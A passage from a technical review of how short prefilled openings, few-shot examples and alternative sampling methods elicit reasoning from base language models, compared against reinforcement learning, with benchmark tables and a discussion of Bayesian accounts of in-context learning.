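| MATH-500 | 42.2 | 77.9 | 75.0 | 72.2 | 86.6 | 86.8 |
| GSM8K | 45.1 | 85.9 | 60.5 | 84.4 | 94.7 | 94.5 |
| AMC 2023 | 30.9 | 59.5 | 66.2 | 46.1 | 72.1 | 71.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 12.0 | 23.3 | 35.2 | 10.1 | 30.0 | 26.6 |
| HumanEval | 50.2 | 69.8 | 68.5 | 86.3 | 82.6 | 88.7 |

On Qwen3-14B, the cue matched RL on mathematics but slightly lowered the programming score. On Olmo-3-7B, the cue scored higher than RL on the school problems in GSM8K, but RL scored 12 points higher on AIME 2024, the hardest test. That 12-point gap is uncertain because AIME 2024 has only 30 problems.

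The cue also helped when the prompt already contained examples. With four worked examples and no cue, Olmo-3-7B scored 38.8% on MATH-500, slightly less than without examples. Adding the cue after the examples raised its score to 67.5% and raised Qwen3-14B's from 52.3% to 83.0%. The scores without the cue were probably low partly because the examples contain short, tidy solutions and nothing in the prompt led the models to write longer ones. With the "Okay" cue and no examples, 97% of Olmo-3-7B's responses included a phrase about checking the work. With a blank line and "To" instead, only 5% did, and accuracy was 56.7%.

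The results were different for SmolLM3-3B, a smaller open model from Hugging Face. Four examples raised its score from about 20% to 38%, and adding its cue after them did not change the score.

### How much of the gain comes from the opening

RL made the cue much more likely. On Olmo-3-7B its probability rose from 0.14 to 0.65, and on Qwen3-14B from 0.04 to 0.58. A rough calculation shows how much this change alone could do for Olmo-3-7B on MATH-500. Suppose that the model is right 78% of the time after the cue, and let *a* be its accuracy after all other openings. Its overall accuracy of 42% gives

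0.14 × 0.78 + 0.86 × a = 0.42, so a ≈ 0.36

If RL changed only the probability of the cue, the new accuracy should be

0.65 × 0.78 + 0.35 × 0.36 ≈ 0.63

That accounts for 21 of the 33 points between 42% and the RL model's 75%. The other 12 could come from better reasoning after the opening, or from how the tests sample text. The probabilities of 0.14 and 0.65 come directly from the models, but the test responses were sampled at temperature 0.6, which favours tokens that are already likely. In the tests, 28% of the base model's responses opened with the cue. Repeating the first calculation with 0.28 instead of 0.14 gives an accuracy of about 28% after other openings, and RL would then need to raise the cue's share to about 94% to reach 75%.

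RL may have come close to that. Some RL responses begin with a few stray words and reach "Okay" only after the first blank line. These don't count as opening with the cue, but they continue in the same way. "Okay" and a comma followed the first blank line in 99% of the RL model's responses. The figures may also describe two different models, since the 0.65 seems to come from the researchers' own training run and the 75% from a model the Allen Institute released.

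The calculation also treats all problems as equally hard. The 78% comes from forcing the cue on every problem. If the base model had used the cue mainly on easy problems, forcing it on hard ones would help less than the success rate of its unforced responses suggests. The evidence slightly suggests the opposite. Responses were correct 71.6% of the time when the model began with a blank line on its own, and 76.6% when the researchers forced a blank line on every problem.

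Wang and colleagues tested the division more directly by having one model start a response and another finish it. They switched models two tokens after the first blank line:

| Model that starts | Model that finishes | MATH-500 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | 41.7 |
| Base | RL | 43.7 |
| RL | Base | 77.7 |
| RL | RL | 75.1 |

The base model did as well as the RL model when the RL model started the response. The second row is weaker evidence than it looks, because a short answer from the base model with no blank line ends before the switch.

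After an edit to a single weight matrix in the last layer, without any RL, the model was nearly as accurate as the prefilled one. The researchers chose the edit to make the cue very likely while changing the layer's output on ordinary text as little as possible.

The gain from RL could also disappear when the prompt changed. After RL, the larger Olmo-3-32B scored 89.7% with the prompt used in training but 54.3% with another zero-shot prompt. Prefilling the response with a blank line and "Okay" raised the second score to 92.4%. The model could therefore still solve the problems under the second prompt, but RL had taught it to start its responses well only under the training prompt.

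### Length, random openings and position

The cue makes the model write more, but the extra length doesn't seem to fully explain why it works. It raised Olmo-3-7B's average response from about 4,800 tokens to 6,700, but some other openings produced responses twice as long as the cue's and still scored below the model with no cue. When all responses were cut off at the same length, those with the cue scored higher at every limit from 1,000 tokens upwards.

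Without the cue, Olmo-3-7B had to answer each problem nine times and take the most common answer to do as well as it did in a single response with the cue. This used 6.7 times as many tokens.

Random openings did not help. Five random pairs of tokens scored from 27% to 42%, compared with 41.5% for no cue in the same test. A blank line alone scored 76.6%, but adding a random token after it lowered the score to between 33% and 47%. "Okay" after a space, with no blank line, scored 74.9%, even though the model almost never starts that way by itself, since "Okay" ranked 542nd on average among its possible first tokens.

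Explicit advice helped less than the cue. The advice came from GEPA, a method in which another language model writes and revises text after seeing which answers were correct. For Olmo-3-7B, GEPA produced "Let's analyze the problem carefully", which scored 67.0%. For Qwen3-14B, it produced a 64-token paragraph about structure and checking, which scored 79.3%, about seven points below "Alright" followed by a comma. Each model had only one GEPA run, so a better instruction may exist.

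The position of the inserted word also mattered. Inserting "Okay" at the start of the first or second paragraph gave 69–71%, but inserting it at the start of the third to sixth gave only 23–30%, below the 38% for no insertion in that test. The researchers compared the model's internal activations with those that training documents produce. At every position, "Okay" initially made the activations more like those for written-out reasoning, but the similarity lasted through the next 128 tokens only in the first two paragraphs. By the third, the earlier text has probably determined the kind of response too firmly for one word to change it.

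### How training gives a word this effect

"Okay" is the first word in about 83% of the reasoning traces in Olmo 3's mid-training data. To find out whether such pairings cause the effect, Wang and colleagues edited the data and trained the model again. They began with Olmo-3-7B as it was at the end of pretraining and gave it 10 billion tokens of mid-training, a tenth of the usual amount. One run used the original text. Another replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout. A third kept that replacement and also put "Okay," in place of the label "Question:" in a collection of short question-and-answer documents. These are the MATH-500 scores, in per cent:

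| Word supplied after a blank line | Original data | "Okay" becomes "chicken" | "Question:" also becomes "Okay," |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cue | 13.8 | 23.3 | 26.7 |
| Okay | 31.9 | 38.3 | 0.2 |
| Chicken | 2.4 | 37.2 | 40.1 |
| Hmm | 30.4 | 37.5 | 40.2 |

With the original data, starting the response to a factorization problem with "Chicken" led the model to invent a puzzle about chicken nuggets. After the replacement, the model wrote "Chicken, so I need to factor the expression" and solved the problem. It still used "chicken" for the bird and the food in other sentences. In the third run, starting with "Okay" made the model write a new question instead of solving the given one, and accuracy fell to 0.2%.

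Full-length mid-training gave the same result at higher accuracy. After training on 100 billion edited tokens, the model scored 76.9% with the "Chicken" cue and 75.1% with "Okay". The edits also worked on SmolLM3-3B, where accuracy with the "Chicken" cue rose from 1.4% to 25.8% when reasoning traces made up a tenth of the training tokens.

Mid-training's pairing of opening words with reasoning doesn't fully explain two of the results. "Okay" still worked after the researchers removed it from the mid-training data, although its probability as an opening word fell from 0.15 to about one in two million. It also helped before mid-training, so part of the effect must come from pretraining. "Hmm" worked almost as well as "Okay", even though it opens only 13 of the 148,607 traces. Pretraining probably teaches the model to associate both words with someone thinking aloud, and mid-training then teaches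 it what such thinking looks like in a mathematics problem.

As a side effect, the edits raised accuracy without a cue from 13.8% to 23.3% and then 26.7%. The edited models began with a solution more often, but the researchers did not establish why. An improvement of a few points in these experiments may therefore have nothing to do with the word under test, though the change from 2.4% to 37.2% is much too large to explain this way.

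The effect of instructions in the prompt also depended on training data. In another run, the researchers replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose", the name of a children's game, throughout the mid-training data. Before the edit, Olmo-3-7B scored 6.4% on MATH-500 with the instruction "Think duck duck goose" and 12.2% with "Think step by step". Afterwards it scored 16.5% and 14.9%. The nonsense instruction then worked at least as well as the sensible one, but both scores were low, and the score for "Think step by step" also rose even though the phrase was no longer in the mid-training data.

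### Other ways to sample reasoning

Prefilling starts the response to every problem with the same words. In 2024, Xuezhi Wang and Denny Zhou showed that trying several different first tokens on each problem can uncover reasoning that greedy decoding does not produce.

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, leave the opening to the model and change how it samples the whole response. Their method, power sampling, aims to draw a response *y* with probability proportional to

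p(y | x)^α

with α = 4. If one response is twice as probable as another under the base model, it becomes 16 times as probable under this rule. The hope is that a base model's most probable responses are also more often correct.

Power sampling differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens each token choice separately. Suppose opening A leads to one continuation, with a total probability of 0.4, and opening B leads to three, with a probability of 0.2 each, or 0.6 together. With an exponent of 2, low-temperature sampling gives A a weight of 0.4² = 0.16 and B a weight of 0.6² = 0.36, so B remains more likely. Power sampling squares the probability of each complete response before adding, so A still has a weight of 0.16 but B has only 3 × 0.2² = 0.12, and A becomes more likely. Power sampling can therefore favour an opening that is less likely at first but leads to a more certain continuation,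 which lowering the temperature cannot do.

No one can list every possible response, so the method approximates the target by repeated rewriting. The model writes a block of 192 tokens. The algorithm then picks a random position in the text so far and has the model rewrite everything from there to the end of the block. It keeps the new version with probability

min{1, [p(new)^α × q(old | new)] / [p(old)^α × q(new | old)]}

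where q(new | old) is the chance of proposing the new version from the old one. After ten such attempts, the model moves on to the next block. For typical MATH-500 responses, this takes almost nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. Karan and Du reported these scores, in per cent:

| Model and test | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
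| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |

Power sampling came within four points of RL on mathematics and beat it on code, which the RL models had not trained on. But low temperature alone, which needs no extra computation, produced most of the improvement on MATH-500. The paper's third model, Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, was already instruction-tuned, so its results provide little evidence about base models.

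Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, found smaller gains when they compared power sampling with sampling at temperature 0.6. Power sampling added 2.4 to 3.5 points on MATH-500 across three models but gave no consistent improvement on AIME. Long solutions were part of the problem on AIME, where the share of responses without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4% and more responses ended in repetition. The rewriting in power sampling favors highly probable text, which includes loops of repeated sentences.

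### What reinforcement learning adds

If two tokens can match RL on MATH-500, RL may add little to what a base model can already do. Yue and colleagues argued for a general version of this view in 2025, after comparing RL and base models over many attempts at each problem. The RL models did better with a few attempts, but the base models caught up with many. On this account, RL mostly reduces the number of attempts a model needs to find solutions it could already reach.

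Later experiments often show the same pattern. Zhang and colleagues used RL to train the base model Qwen3-4B and tested it on 120 AIME problems. Training raised the share it solved in one attempt from 10.3% to 19.8%, but with 256 attempts, the trained model solved 61.4% and the base model 61.6%. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that a small Qwen model got wrong with greedy decoding before RL but solved after it. Without RL, the model solved all 29 within 64 samples.

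However, measuring success in any of many attempts can overstate a model's ability. AIME has 1,000 possible answers, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. Models guess better than random, and a base model that produces a wide variety of answers benefits most from this measure.

The arithmetic of RL gives another reason to expect it to build on existing abilities. In GRPO, the method behind most of these models, the trainer samples a group of responses to a problem and gives each one a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. In the version that Wang and colleagues used, the strength with which training reinforces a response is

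reward − average reward of the group

If all the responses in a group fail, every value is zero and the problem has no effect on the model, so plain RL can't reinforce solutions that the model never samples. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) addresses this by giving the model guidance from a teacher on a few problems at the edge of its ability. Once some responses succeed, RL can reinforce them. Success within 256 attempts improved more consistently with this method than with plain RL.

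There is also evidence that RL can extend what a model can do without such help. ProRL, a 2025 project that trained for much longer than usual, reported solving problems that the base model had failed despite extensive sampling, according to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026). In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, 2,000 more training steps after an apparent plateau raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%, even under lenient scoring.

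*Ring-Zero* (2026) tracked a trillion-parameter model and found a different order of events. The share of problems the model solved within 1,024 attempts rose early in training and then levelled off, while its accuracy on a single attempt kept climbing. The paper counts the early rise as an expansion of the model's reasoning but also describes the new patterns as "dormant during pretraining", which makes them sound more like unused abilities than new ones.

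*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) found that RL slightly expanded the set of problems that tool-using agents could solve on one type of question, making five problems solvable and one unsolvable. The training did not include mathematics, and the same agents solved 84 MATH-500 problems both before and after it.

A different approach is to look for the places in a response where RL makes its difference. Zhang and colleagues ran the base and RL versions of Qwen3-4B side by side. Wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differed, the researchers used the RL model's token, and otherwise they sampled from the base model. They compared this with supplying only "Alright", the first word of nearly every RL response:

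| Method | AIME problems solved in one attempt (%) |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0 |
| Base model starting with "Alright" | 13.2 |
| Same start, base model's top token at each disagreement | 14.7 |
| Same start, RL model's top token at each disagreement | 18.4 |
| RL model | 19.3 |

The opening recovered about a third of the gain. Later tokens recovered most of the rest, although the RL model supplied only about 4% of the text. The opening's share is uncertain because the base model's score varied between 8.2% and 10.3% across runs, and starting the response with "Alright, I" gave a score of only 11.6%.

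The later choices are hard to imitate with a rule. RL models often write "Wait" before checking a step, so the researchers tried inserting "Wait" into the base model's responses where they expected it. Accuracy fell to 4.5%. Knowing when to check seems to matter more than the word itself. In the successful responses the researchers examined, about three-quarters of the RL model's replacements were ordinary wording changes.

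These results are compatible with those of Wang and colleagues if the opening matters most on problems that a model can solve once it starts properly. On harder problems, the model also has to notice mistakes and change course. With its cue, Olmo-3-7B matched RL on MATH-500 but not on AIME, which fits this explanation. The results for Qwen3-14B don't fit, because with its cue it roughly matched RL on MATH-500 and scored slightly higher than RL on AIME.

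Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, intervened in the models' activations instead. They sorted sentences from trained models' reasoning into 5 to 15 kinds, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. For each kind, they found a direction in the base model's activations that pushes the model towards that behaviour. The base model then wrote the solution, while the trained model determined which direction to apply and when.

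Pushing the base model on roughly 5–12% of tokens recovered about 76% of the gain from RL, averaged over four pairs of models and three mathematics tests. In the largest RL pair, built on Qwen2.5-32B, the base model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 61.1% to 81.8%, compared with 95.8% for the RL model. Pushing in random directions lowered accuracy below that of the plain base model.

The same method recovered only 11% of the gain in models trained by distillation, that is, by imitating a stronger model's solutions. With Qwen2.5-32B again as the base model, the score rose only from 61.0% to 66.4%, while the distilled model scored 97.5%. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RL mainly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has, while distillation adds new ones. They acknowledge that their method may just be worse at capturing what distillation does. All four RL pairs also started from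 Qwen2.5 models, which often write solutions to bare questions, so the result may not carry over to other base models.

### When the ability is weak or missing

Wang and colleagues found no effective opening for Llama-3.1-8B. The model scored 0.5% on MATH-500 with their zero-shot prompt and between 0.3% and 2.0% with the openings they tried. Four worked examples raised the score to 18.7%, and adding a blank line and "Okay" after them lowered it to 15.3%.

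Part of the failure came from the search. Without a cue, 94% of the model's responses contained no answer that the program could find. The search counted missing answers as agreeing with one another, so an opening that never produced an answer looked excellent. The safeguard against such openings applied only if the share of missing answers rose by more than 10 points, which is impossible when it starts at 94%. The opening with the lowest entropy was the marker that ends a text.

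The scores near zero understate Llama-3.1-8B's mathematical ability, since Venhoff and colleagues measured 32.3% on MATH-500 with a different prompt and another language model as the grader. But even 32.3% is low compared with Olmo-3-7B's score with a cue, and no opening can bring out a solution that the model can't produce. The examples helped Llama in a way that the tested openings did not, perhaps only by showing how to lay out a solution and its final answer.

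Some abilities are missing in a more basic sense. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) trained models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on at least a trillion tokens and tested them before any mid-training. One test prompt gives the birth years of three people and states that each of three others was born in the same year as one of the first three. It ends partway through a sentence about someone in the second group, and the model must supply that person's birth year. To do this, the model must work out which of the first three people shares that birth year and then recall the year, without writing out any intermediate steps.

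Random guessing among the three years would score 33.3%, and nearly all the models scored within five points of that. Only the 8-billion-parameter models built on the Transformer, the standard design for language models, did better, at about 50%. Adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of that advantage. The models understood the format, since they scored at least 99% when the prompt stated the year directly. Changing the wording or answer format did not affect the two-step result.

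A model that can't combine two facts internally may still combine them in writing. If it first writes down whose birth year matches, each remaining step is a simple lookup of a kind these models already do almost perfectly. An opening that leads to written steps can therefore make up for weak internal reasoning, provided the model can carry out each step. For skills the model lacks entirely, Allen-Zhu recommends adding reasoning examples early in pretraining. In one of his earlier experiments, a model pretrained only on error-free solutions did not learn to correct mistakes from brief fine-tuning. Learning to do so took about as much further training as the pretraining itself.

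## The argument that examples only set the context

A blank line and "Okay" contain no mathematics, yet for some base models they do more than four solved problems. If two tokens can release an ability the model already has, solved problems may work in the same way. The argument for this view has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A base model continues a text with whatever its training has made probable.
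2. After a bare question, many of the probable continuations are not solutions.
3. After a few solved examples and a new question, the probable continuation is a solution.
4. When the model writes a solution, it is right about as often with the examples as without them.
5. So the gain from examples needs no learning while the model is running.

Premise 4 is easy to overlook, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it. Ignoring correct answers given without any working,

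p(correct | prompt) ≈ p(solution | prompt) × p(correct | solution, prompt)

Premises 1 to 3 are only about how likely the model is to write a solution. If the examples also showed the model a useful method, its solutions would be correct more often, and the conclusion could be false even if all three premises were true.

Premise 2 also fails for some models, such as the Qwen2.5 models, which already answer questions without examples and can score lower when examples are added. And if a model's solutions are almost never correct, as with GPT-3 on five-digit addition, getting it to write more solutions hardly helps.

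### Locating a learned task

Brown and colleagues called language models "few-shot learners" in the title of their paper. In *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, Reynolds and McDonell (2021) replied that GPT-3 often learns nothing from the examples in its prompt. They argued that the examples' main function is "task location in the model's existing space of learned tasks", which is close to what Pan and colleagues later called task recognition.

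They argued that because GPT-3 learned from text by so many writers, a good prompt has to make unwanted continuations unlikely as well as allow the wanted one. Examples can do this because ordinary writing is full of lists that repeat one pattern with different contents.

Their test was translation from French to English. They scored the output with BLEU, which measures on a scale from 0 to 100 how closely a translation's wording matches a human one. One prompt format was very plain, with "French:" before the French sentence and "English:" on the next line. They compared it with the format Brown and colleagues had used, on two GPT-3 models called Babbage and Curie:

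| Prompt | Examples | Babbage | Curie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original format | 0 | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| Original format | 1 | 21.8 | 24.1 |
| Original format | 10 | 25.1 | 27.9 |
| Plain colon format | 0 | 23.5 | 33.3 |
| Plain colon format | 1 | 18.0 | 27.6 |
| Plain colon format | 10 | 24.1 | 33.4 |
| Sentence about a "masterful French translator" | 0 | 26.5 | 32.9 |

On Curie, the plain format without examples scored 33.3, while ten examples in the original format scored 27.9. Adding ten examples to the plain format made almost no difference. On Babbage, ten examples in the original format scored slightly higher than the plain format without examples, but the sentence about the translator scored higher than both. A single example lowered the plain format's score on both models. Reynolds and McDonell read the output and found that GPT-3 was treating the example as part of a continuing story.

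Reynolds and McDonell did not show that a prompt without examples can match the best few-shot prompt. Brown and colleagues had reported a score of 38.3 with 64 examples for the model that is probably Curie, but limits on OpenAI's service kept Reynolds and McDonell from repeating that test. Their one-example score in the original format was also well below the one Brown and colleagues reported (24.1 against 31.4), so the 38.3 and the 33.3 are not directly comparable.

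Translation is also weak evidence about reasoning. Nobody could learn French from ten pairs of sentences, so the model's knowledge of French had to come from pretraining, whatever the experiment found. Ten solved word problems could conceivably teach something useful, such as working out each intermediate quantity before combining them. The label "English:" after a French sentence also determines almost everything about the next line except its wording, whereas "Solution:" leaves open how long the working should be and which steps it should take. BLEU gives credit for a partly correct translation, while one slip in a word problem usually makes the final answer wrong.

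### The Bayesian version

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, turned the idea of locating a task into a calculation. They suppose that every training document has a hidden "concept", which is roughly the type of document it is. Wikipedia biographies, for example, tend to go from a name to a nationality to an occupation. To predict the next word well, a model has to infer the concept from the text so far. Its prediction is then an average over concepts, weighted by how probable each one is given the prompt:

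p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt)

Each concept is weighted by its probability given the prompt. By Bayes' rule, this is proportional to the concept's prior probability, meaning how common it is in the training data, times the probability of the prompt under that concept. When the prompt is "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", most of the weight goes to biographies, and GPT-3 continues with "Polish".

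The difficulty is that real biographies don't jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". A few-shot prompt strings together unrelated pieces, so it is improbable text under every concept, and the standard theorems about Bayesian updating do not cover it. Xie and colleagues proved that the weights can still settle on the right concept if the following assumptions hold:

- The training documents come from a mixture of hidden Markov models. In such a model, a process moves step by step between hidden states, and each state produces a token. The concept sets the probability of each move.
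- The language model reproduces the distribution of these documents exactly.
- The examples are independent, have the same length and share one concept, which also occurs in the training data.
- A separator such as a line break divides the examples, and no concept makes the separator much more likely than the others do.
- Each example begins roughly as text after a separator would begin in a training document with that concept.
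- Under the right concept, every move between hidden states is possible, so the prompt's odd jumps are improbable but never impossible.

The theorem also requires the right concept, *θ*\*, to be distinguishable from every other concept *θ*:

KL₁(θ\* ‖ θ) + … + KL_k(θ\* ‖ θ) > ε_start + ε_delim

The left side sums how far the wrong concept's predictions diverge from the right concept's over the *k* tokens of an example. The right side bounds the misleading evidence from the jumps between examples. When the condition holds, each new example shrinks the wrong concept's weight by a roughly constant factor. As the number of examples grows without limit, the model's top answer becomes the most probable answer under the right concept. When some concepts are too similar to distinguish, the error still falls as the examples get longer.

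This result concerns unlimited examples in artificial documents, so we can't use it to predict what four examples will do for a model trained on web text. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) likewise cautions that the theorem does not show that any prompt in ordinary language triggers Bayesian inference.

Xie and colleagues also trained small networks on about 10 million tokens of documents that fit the theory, drawn from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number of examples and with their length. Examples did not help when the training documents all shared one concept, or when the prompt used a concept that was not in the training documents. In some settings, a few examples lowered accuracy and more examples restored it, perhaps because the odd structure of the prompt was distracting.

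The theory considers only the training documents, so it does not account for a difference between two kinds of network. With 64 examples, an LSTM, an older kind of network, reached 95.8% accuracy, while the largest transformer reached 84.7%, even though the LSTM was slightly worse at predicting ordinary documents. How well a network uses examples therefore depends on more than how well it has learned its training text.

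### An example with three types of document

A small calculation shows how much examples could do without any learning. The numbers here are invented. Suppose that a mathematics question appears in three types of document:

- Worked solutions make up 10% of the documents, and the model is right 60% of the time when it continues one.
- Short answer keys make up 30%, and the model is right 15% of the time.
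- Lists of questions without answers make up 60%, and the model never gives an answer.

Without examples, the expected accuracy is

0.1 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.15 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.105

or 10.5%. Now put one worked example before the question. Suppose that such text is ten times less likely in an answer key than among worked solutions, and a hundred times less likely in a list of questions. Multiplying each prior by these relative likelihoods of 1, 0.1 and 0.01 gives 0.1, 0.03 and 0.006, which add up to 0.136. Dividing each by this total gives the new probabilities of the three types, and every further example repeats the multiplication:

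| Examples | Worked solutions (%) | Answer keys (%) | Question lists (%) | Expected accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 30.0 | 60.0 | 10.5 |
| 1 | 73.5 | 22.1 | 4.4 | 47.4 |
| 2 | 97.0 | 2.9 | 0.1 | 58.7 |
| 3 | 99.7 | 0.3 | under 0.1 | 59.9 |

Accuracy rises more than fivefold only because the weights on the document types change. The model gets no better at continuing any of them. Real scores sometimes jump like this too. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base, for example, started solving programming problems once its prompt included a single example.

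### Four predictions

**Gains level off.** Once worked solutions have nearly all the weight, further examples can add almost nothing, and accuracy stays just under 60%. A flat curve alone is weak evidence that examples only set the context, because a model that learned from its examples would also stop improving at some point. Stronger evidence would be very different prompts levelling off at the same score.

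In practice, prompts that all signal "worked solutions" often produce different results. For example, Olmo-3-7B did far better with its two-token opening than with four worked examples. The argument can explain this if "worked solutions" covers several types of document, such as short textbook answers and long passages of thinking aloud, each with its own maximum accuracy. But the argument is hard to refute if it can add a new document type after every surprising result.

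**Other cues can replace examples.** Bayes' rule uses only the relative likelihood of the text under each document type. In the calculation above, any text with likelihoods of 1, 0.1 and 0.01 has the same effect as a worked example, even if it contains no mathematics. Prefilled openings fit this prediction for some models. An instruction should work too, but only if the training data often paired such instructions with the desired kind of text.

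**Wrong answers in the right form do little harm.** Suppose each example has the usual layout and steps but a wrong final number. If that number is equally unlikely in all three types of document, it lowers every likelihood by the same factor, and the weights don't change. A post on the Stanford AI Lab blog explains that the questions, the kind of answers and the format all help to identify the task, so random answers remove only one clue, the link between question and answer. In the classification tests it describes, random labels lowered accuracy only slightly.

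The same calculation can also predict that a wrong example does a lot of harm. Suppose that one in ten worked-solution documents is careless, and that the model is right 15% of the time when it continues a careless document and 65% of the time when it continues a careful one. Its average accuracy is still 60%. If a wrong answer is 20 times as likely in a careless document as in a careful one, a single wrong example raises the careless share from 10% to 69% and cuts the model's accuracy from 60% to about 31%. Whether the calculation predicts little harm therefore depends on how common careless documents are in the training data and how much more likely a wrong answer is in them.

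**Models don't acquire rules that were absent from training.** A document type with a prior of zero still has a weight of zero no matter how many examples the prompt contains. If no training document gave answers that were all one too high, a model that only selects among known types could not learn that pattern from a prompt.

This prediction most clearly separates the argument from task learning, but it is difficult to test because "absent" is hard to define. The Stanford AI Lab post acknowledges that GPT-3 almost perfectly learned an invented task that matched sports with animals and vegetables with sports. The post suggests that a concept may be a combination of parts, so a model can assemble a new task from familiar operations such as swapping labels.

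*The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) shows how far such selection can go. It describes a small transformer trained to infer one-to-one mappings between symbols. On 2,000 mappings kept out of training, the uncertainty in its predictions differed from that of exact Bayesian inference by only 0.003 bits on average. Even 20 symbols allow more than 2 × 10¹⁸ such mappings, so training could include only a tiny fraction of them. If a model can select from that many mappings, selecting the right one is hard to distinguish from learning a new rule.

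### Do models update like Bayesians?

The informal argument requires only that examples shift probability towards solutions. The Bayesian version also specifies how far each example should shift it. Researchers have tested this mostly on coin flips, where the right answer is easy to calculate. If every bias is equally likely beforehand and *h* of *n* flips land heads, the probability of heads on the next flip is

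(h + 1) / (n + 2)

After seven heads in ten flips, for example, it is 8/12, or 67%.

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, ran this test on several open models, both base and instruction-tuned. Without examples, every model favoured heads. Telling a base model how often the coin lands heads made little difference, and it still gave heads a probability of roughly 60–80%. Showing it three flips was enough for a clear improvement, so a sequence of flips was apparently a much better cue for a base model than a statement of the odds. However, even 100 flips did not bring the predictions fully into line with the coin.

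The researchers then changed the coin's bias halfway through, from 75% heads to 25%. The models followed the change faster than the formula predicts, as if older flips counted for less. Gupta and colleagues described this with running totals for heads and tails that shrink by a factor γ before each new flip is added. When γ is 1, this is ordinary Bayesian updating. When γ is 0.9, a flip from 20 steps earlier has 12% of its original weight. Values below 1 fitted the models' behavior better, in some cases almost perfectly.

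Larger models are not consistently closer to the formula. Gupta and colleagues found that a bigger model in one family was often slightly worse. *BayesBench* (2026) gave models 100 flips one at a time and found that their estimates usually moved in the right direction. Smaller models' estimates stayed too close to 50%, while larger models often became too confident.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, used a test that doesn't depend on the model's prior. Suppose a model has seen 50 coin flips and gives heads a probability of 60%. It then generates 25 more flips itself. Its estimate may go up or down in any one run, but the average over many runs should still be 60%, because the generated flips contain no new information about the coin. Statisticians call this the martingale property. Any Bayesian learner has this property if it treats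 the order of the flips as irrelevant.

When generating 25 coin flips, most models passed most of the tests, and GPT-4 was the main exception. Failures became more common at 100 flips. On numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3 did better on coin flips than GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, perhaps because OpenAI had tuned the later two to follow instructions. Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

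Even a good approximation can be expected to fail on some long sequences. If it has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step, it has a 22% chance of at least one error over 25 steps and a 63% chance over 100. Falck and colleagues raise this problem, so they put more weight on short sequences. *Position* (2025), a paper about networks trained specifically to make Bayesian predictions, found that even these networks depart slightly from the martingale property in the first few steps.

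The test also rules out less than the conclusion suggests. A Bayesian learner that allows the coin's bias to change over time would not treat the flips as interchangeable, so it could fail too. Order nearly always matters in text, so training on text could favour hypotheses that allow for change over time. Such hypotheses would also explain the fading memory that Gupta and colleagues found.

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) gave a different reply in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*. They accept that the order of examples affects predictions and that this rules out exact Bayesian inference over interchangeable examples, but they think it is more useful to ask how much worse the predictions are as a result. They measured the gap in bits, using sequences 256 symbols long. An ideal predictor needs one bit to record a fair coin flip. When the sequences used two different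 symbols, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model needed 0.020 bits more per symbol than the ideal Bayesian predictor, and the 14-billion-parameter model needed 0.011 more. With four symbols, the gaps were 0.039 and 0.022 bits.

After 256 symbols, almost any sensible method gives similar predictions, so these small gaps are weak evidence of which method the model uses. Short sequences are more informative because a predictor that only copies the observed frequencies gives zero probability to any symbol it hasn't seen. The Qwen model gave unseen symbols some probability, as a Bayesian predictor would. Its predictions were closer to the Bayesian ones than to the observed frequencies, especially when it had seen few symbols. On a harder task, predicting the next number from pairs of related numbers, the gap was 0.39 bits after 25 pairs and 0.13 bits after 100.

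Models do much worse when they have to state their probabilities in words. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, had models play Twenty Questions and classify invented proteins from experimental results. Without written reasoning, the models' answers were far from what Bayes' rule gives, even when they had every number needed for the calculation. With reasoning switched on, newer models got the simpler protein problems almost exactly right. The study mostly tests explicit calculation, and nearly all the models had been tuned, so it provides little evidence about how a base model weighs types of document when it predicts the next token.

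A model may also predict well without being able to state the rule behind the examples. Liu, Wan and Liu (2026), in *Beyond Prediction*, gave four instruction-tuned models 100 or 200 labelled examples, enough to leave only one possible rule. The models often labelled new cases accurately but stated the rule incorrectly, typically by adding irrelevant attributes. They may have found the rule without being able to describe it, or they may have used a simpler method that usually gives the same labels. In the second case, saying that the examples "located" the task would overstate what they achieved.

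A Bayesian description can be useful even if a system follows it only roughly, as *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) argues. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, used one to predict how performance changes with the number of examples, *n*:

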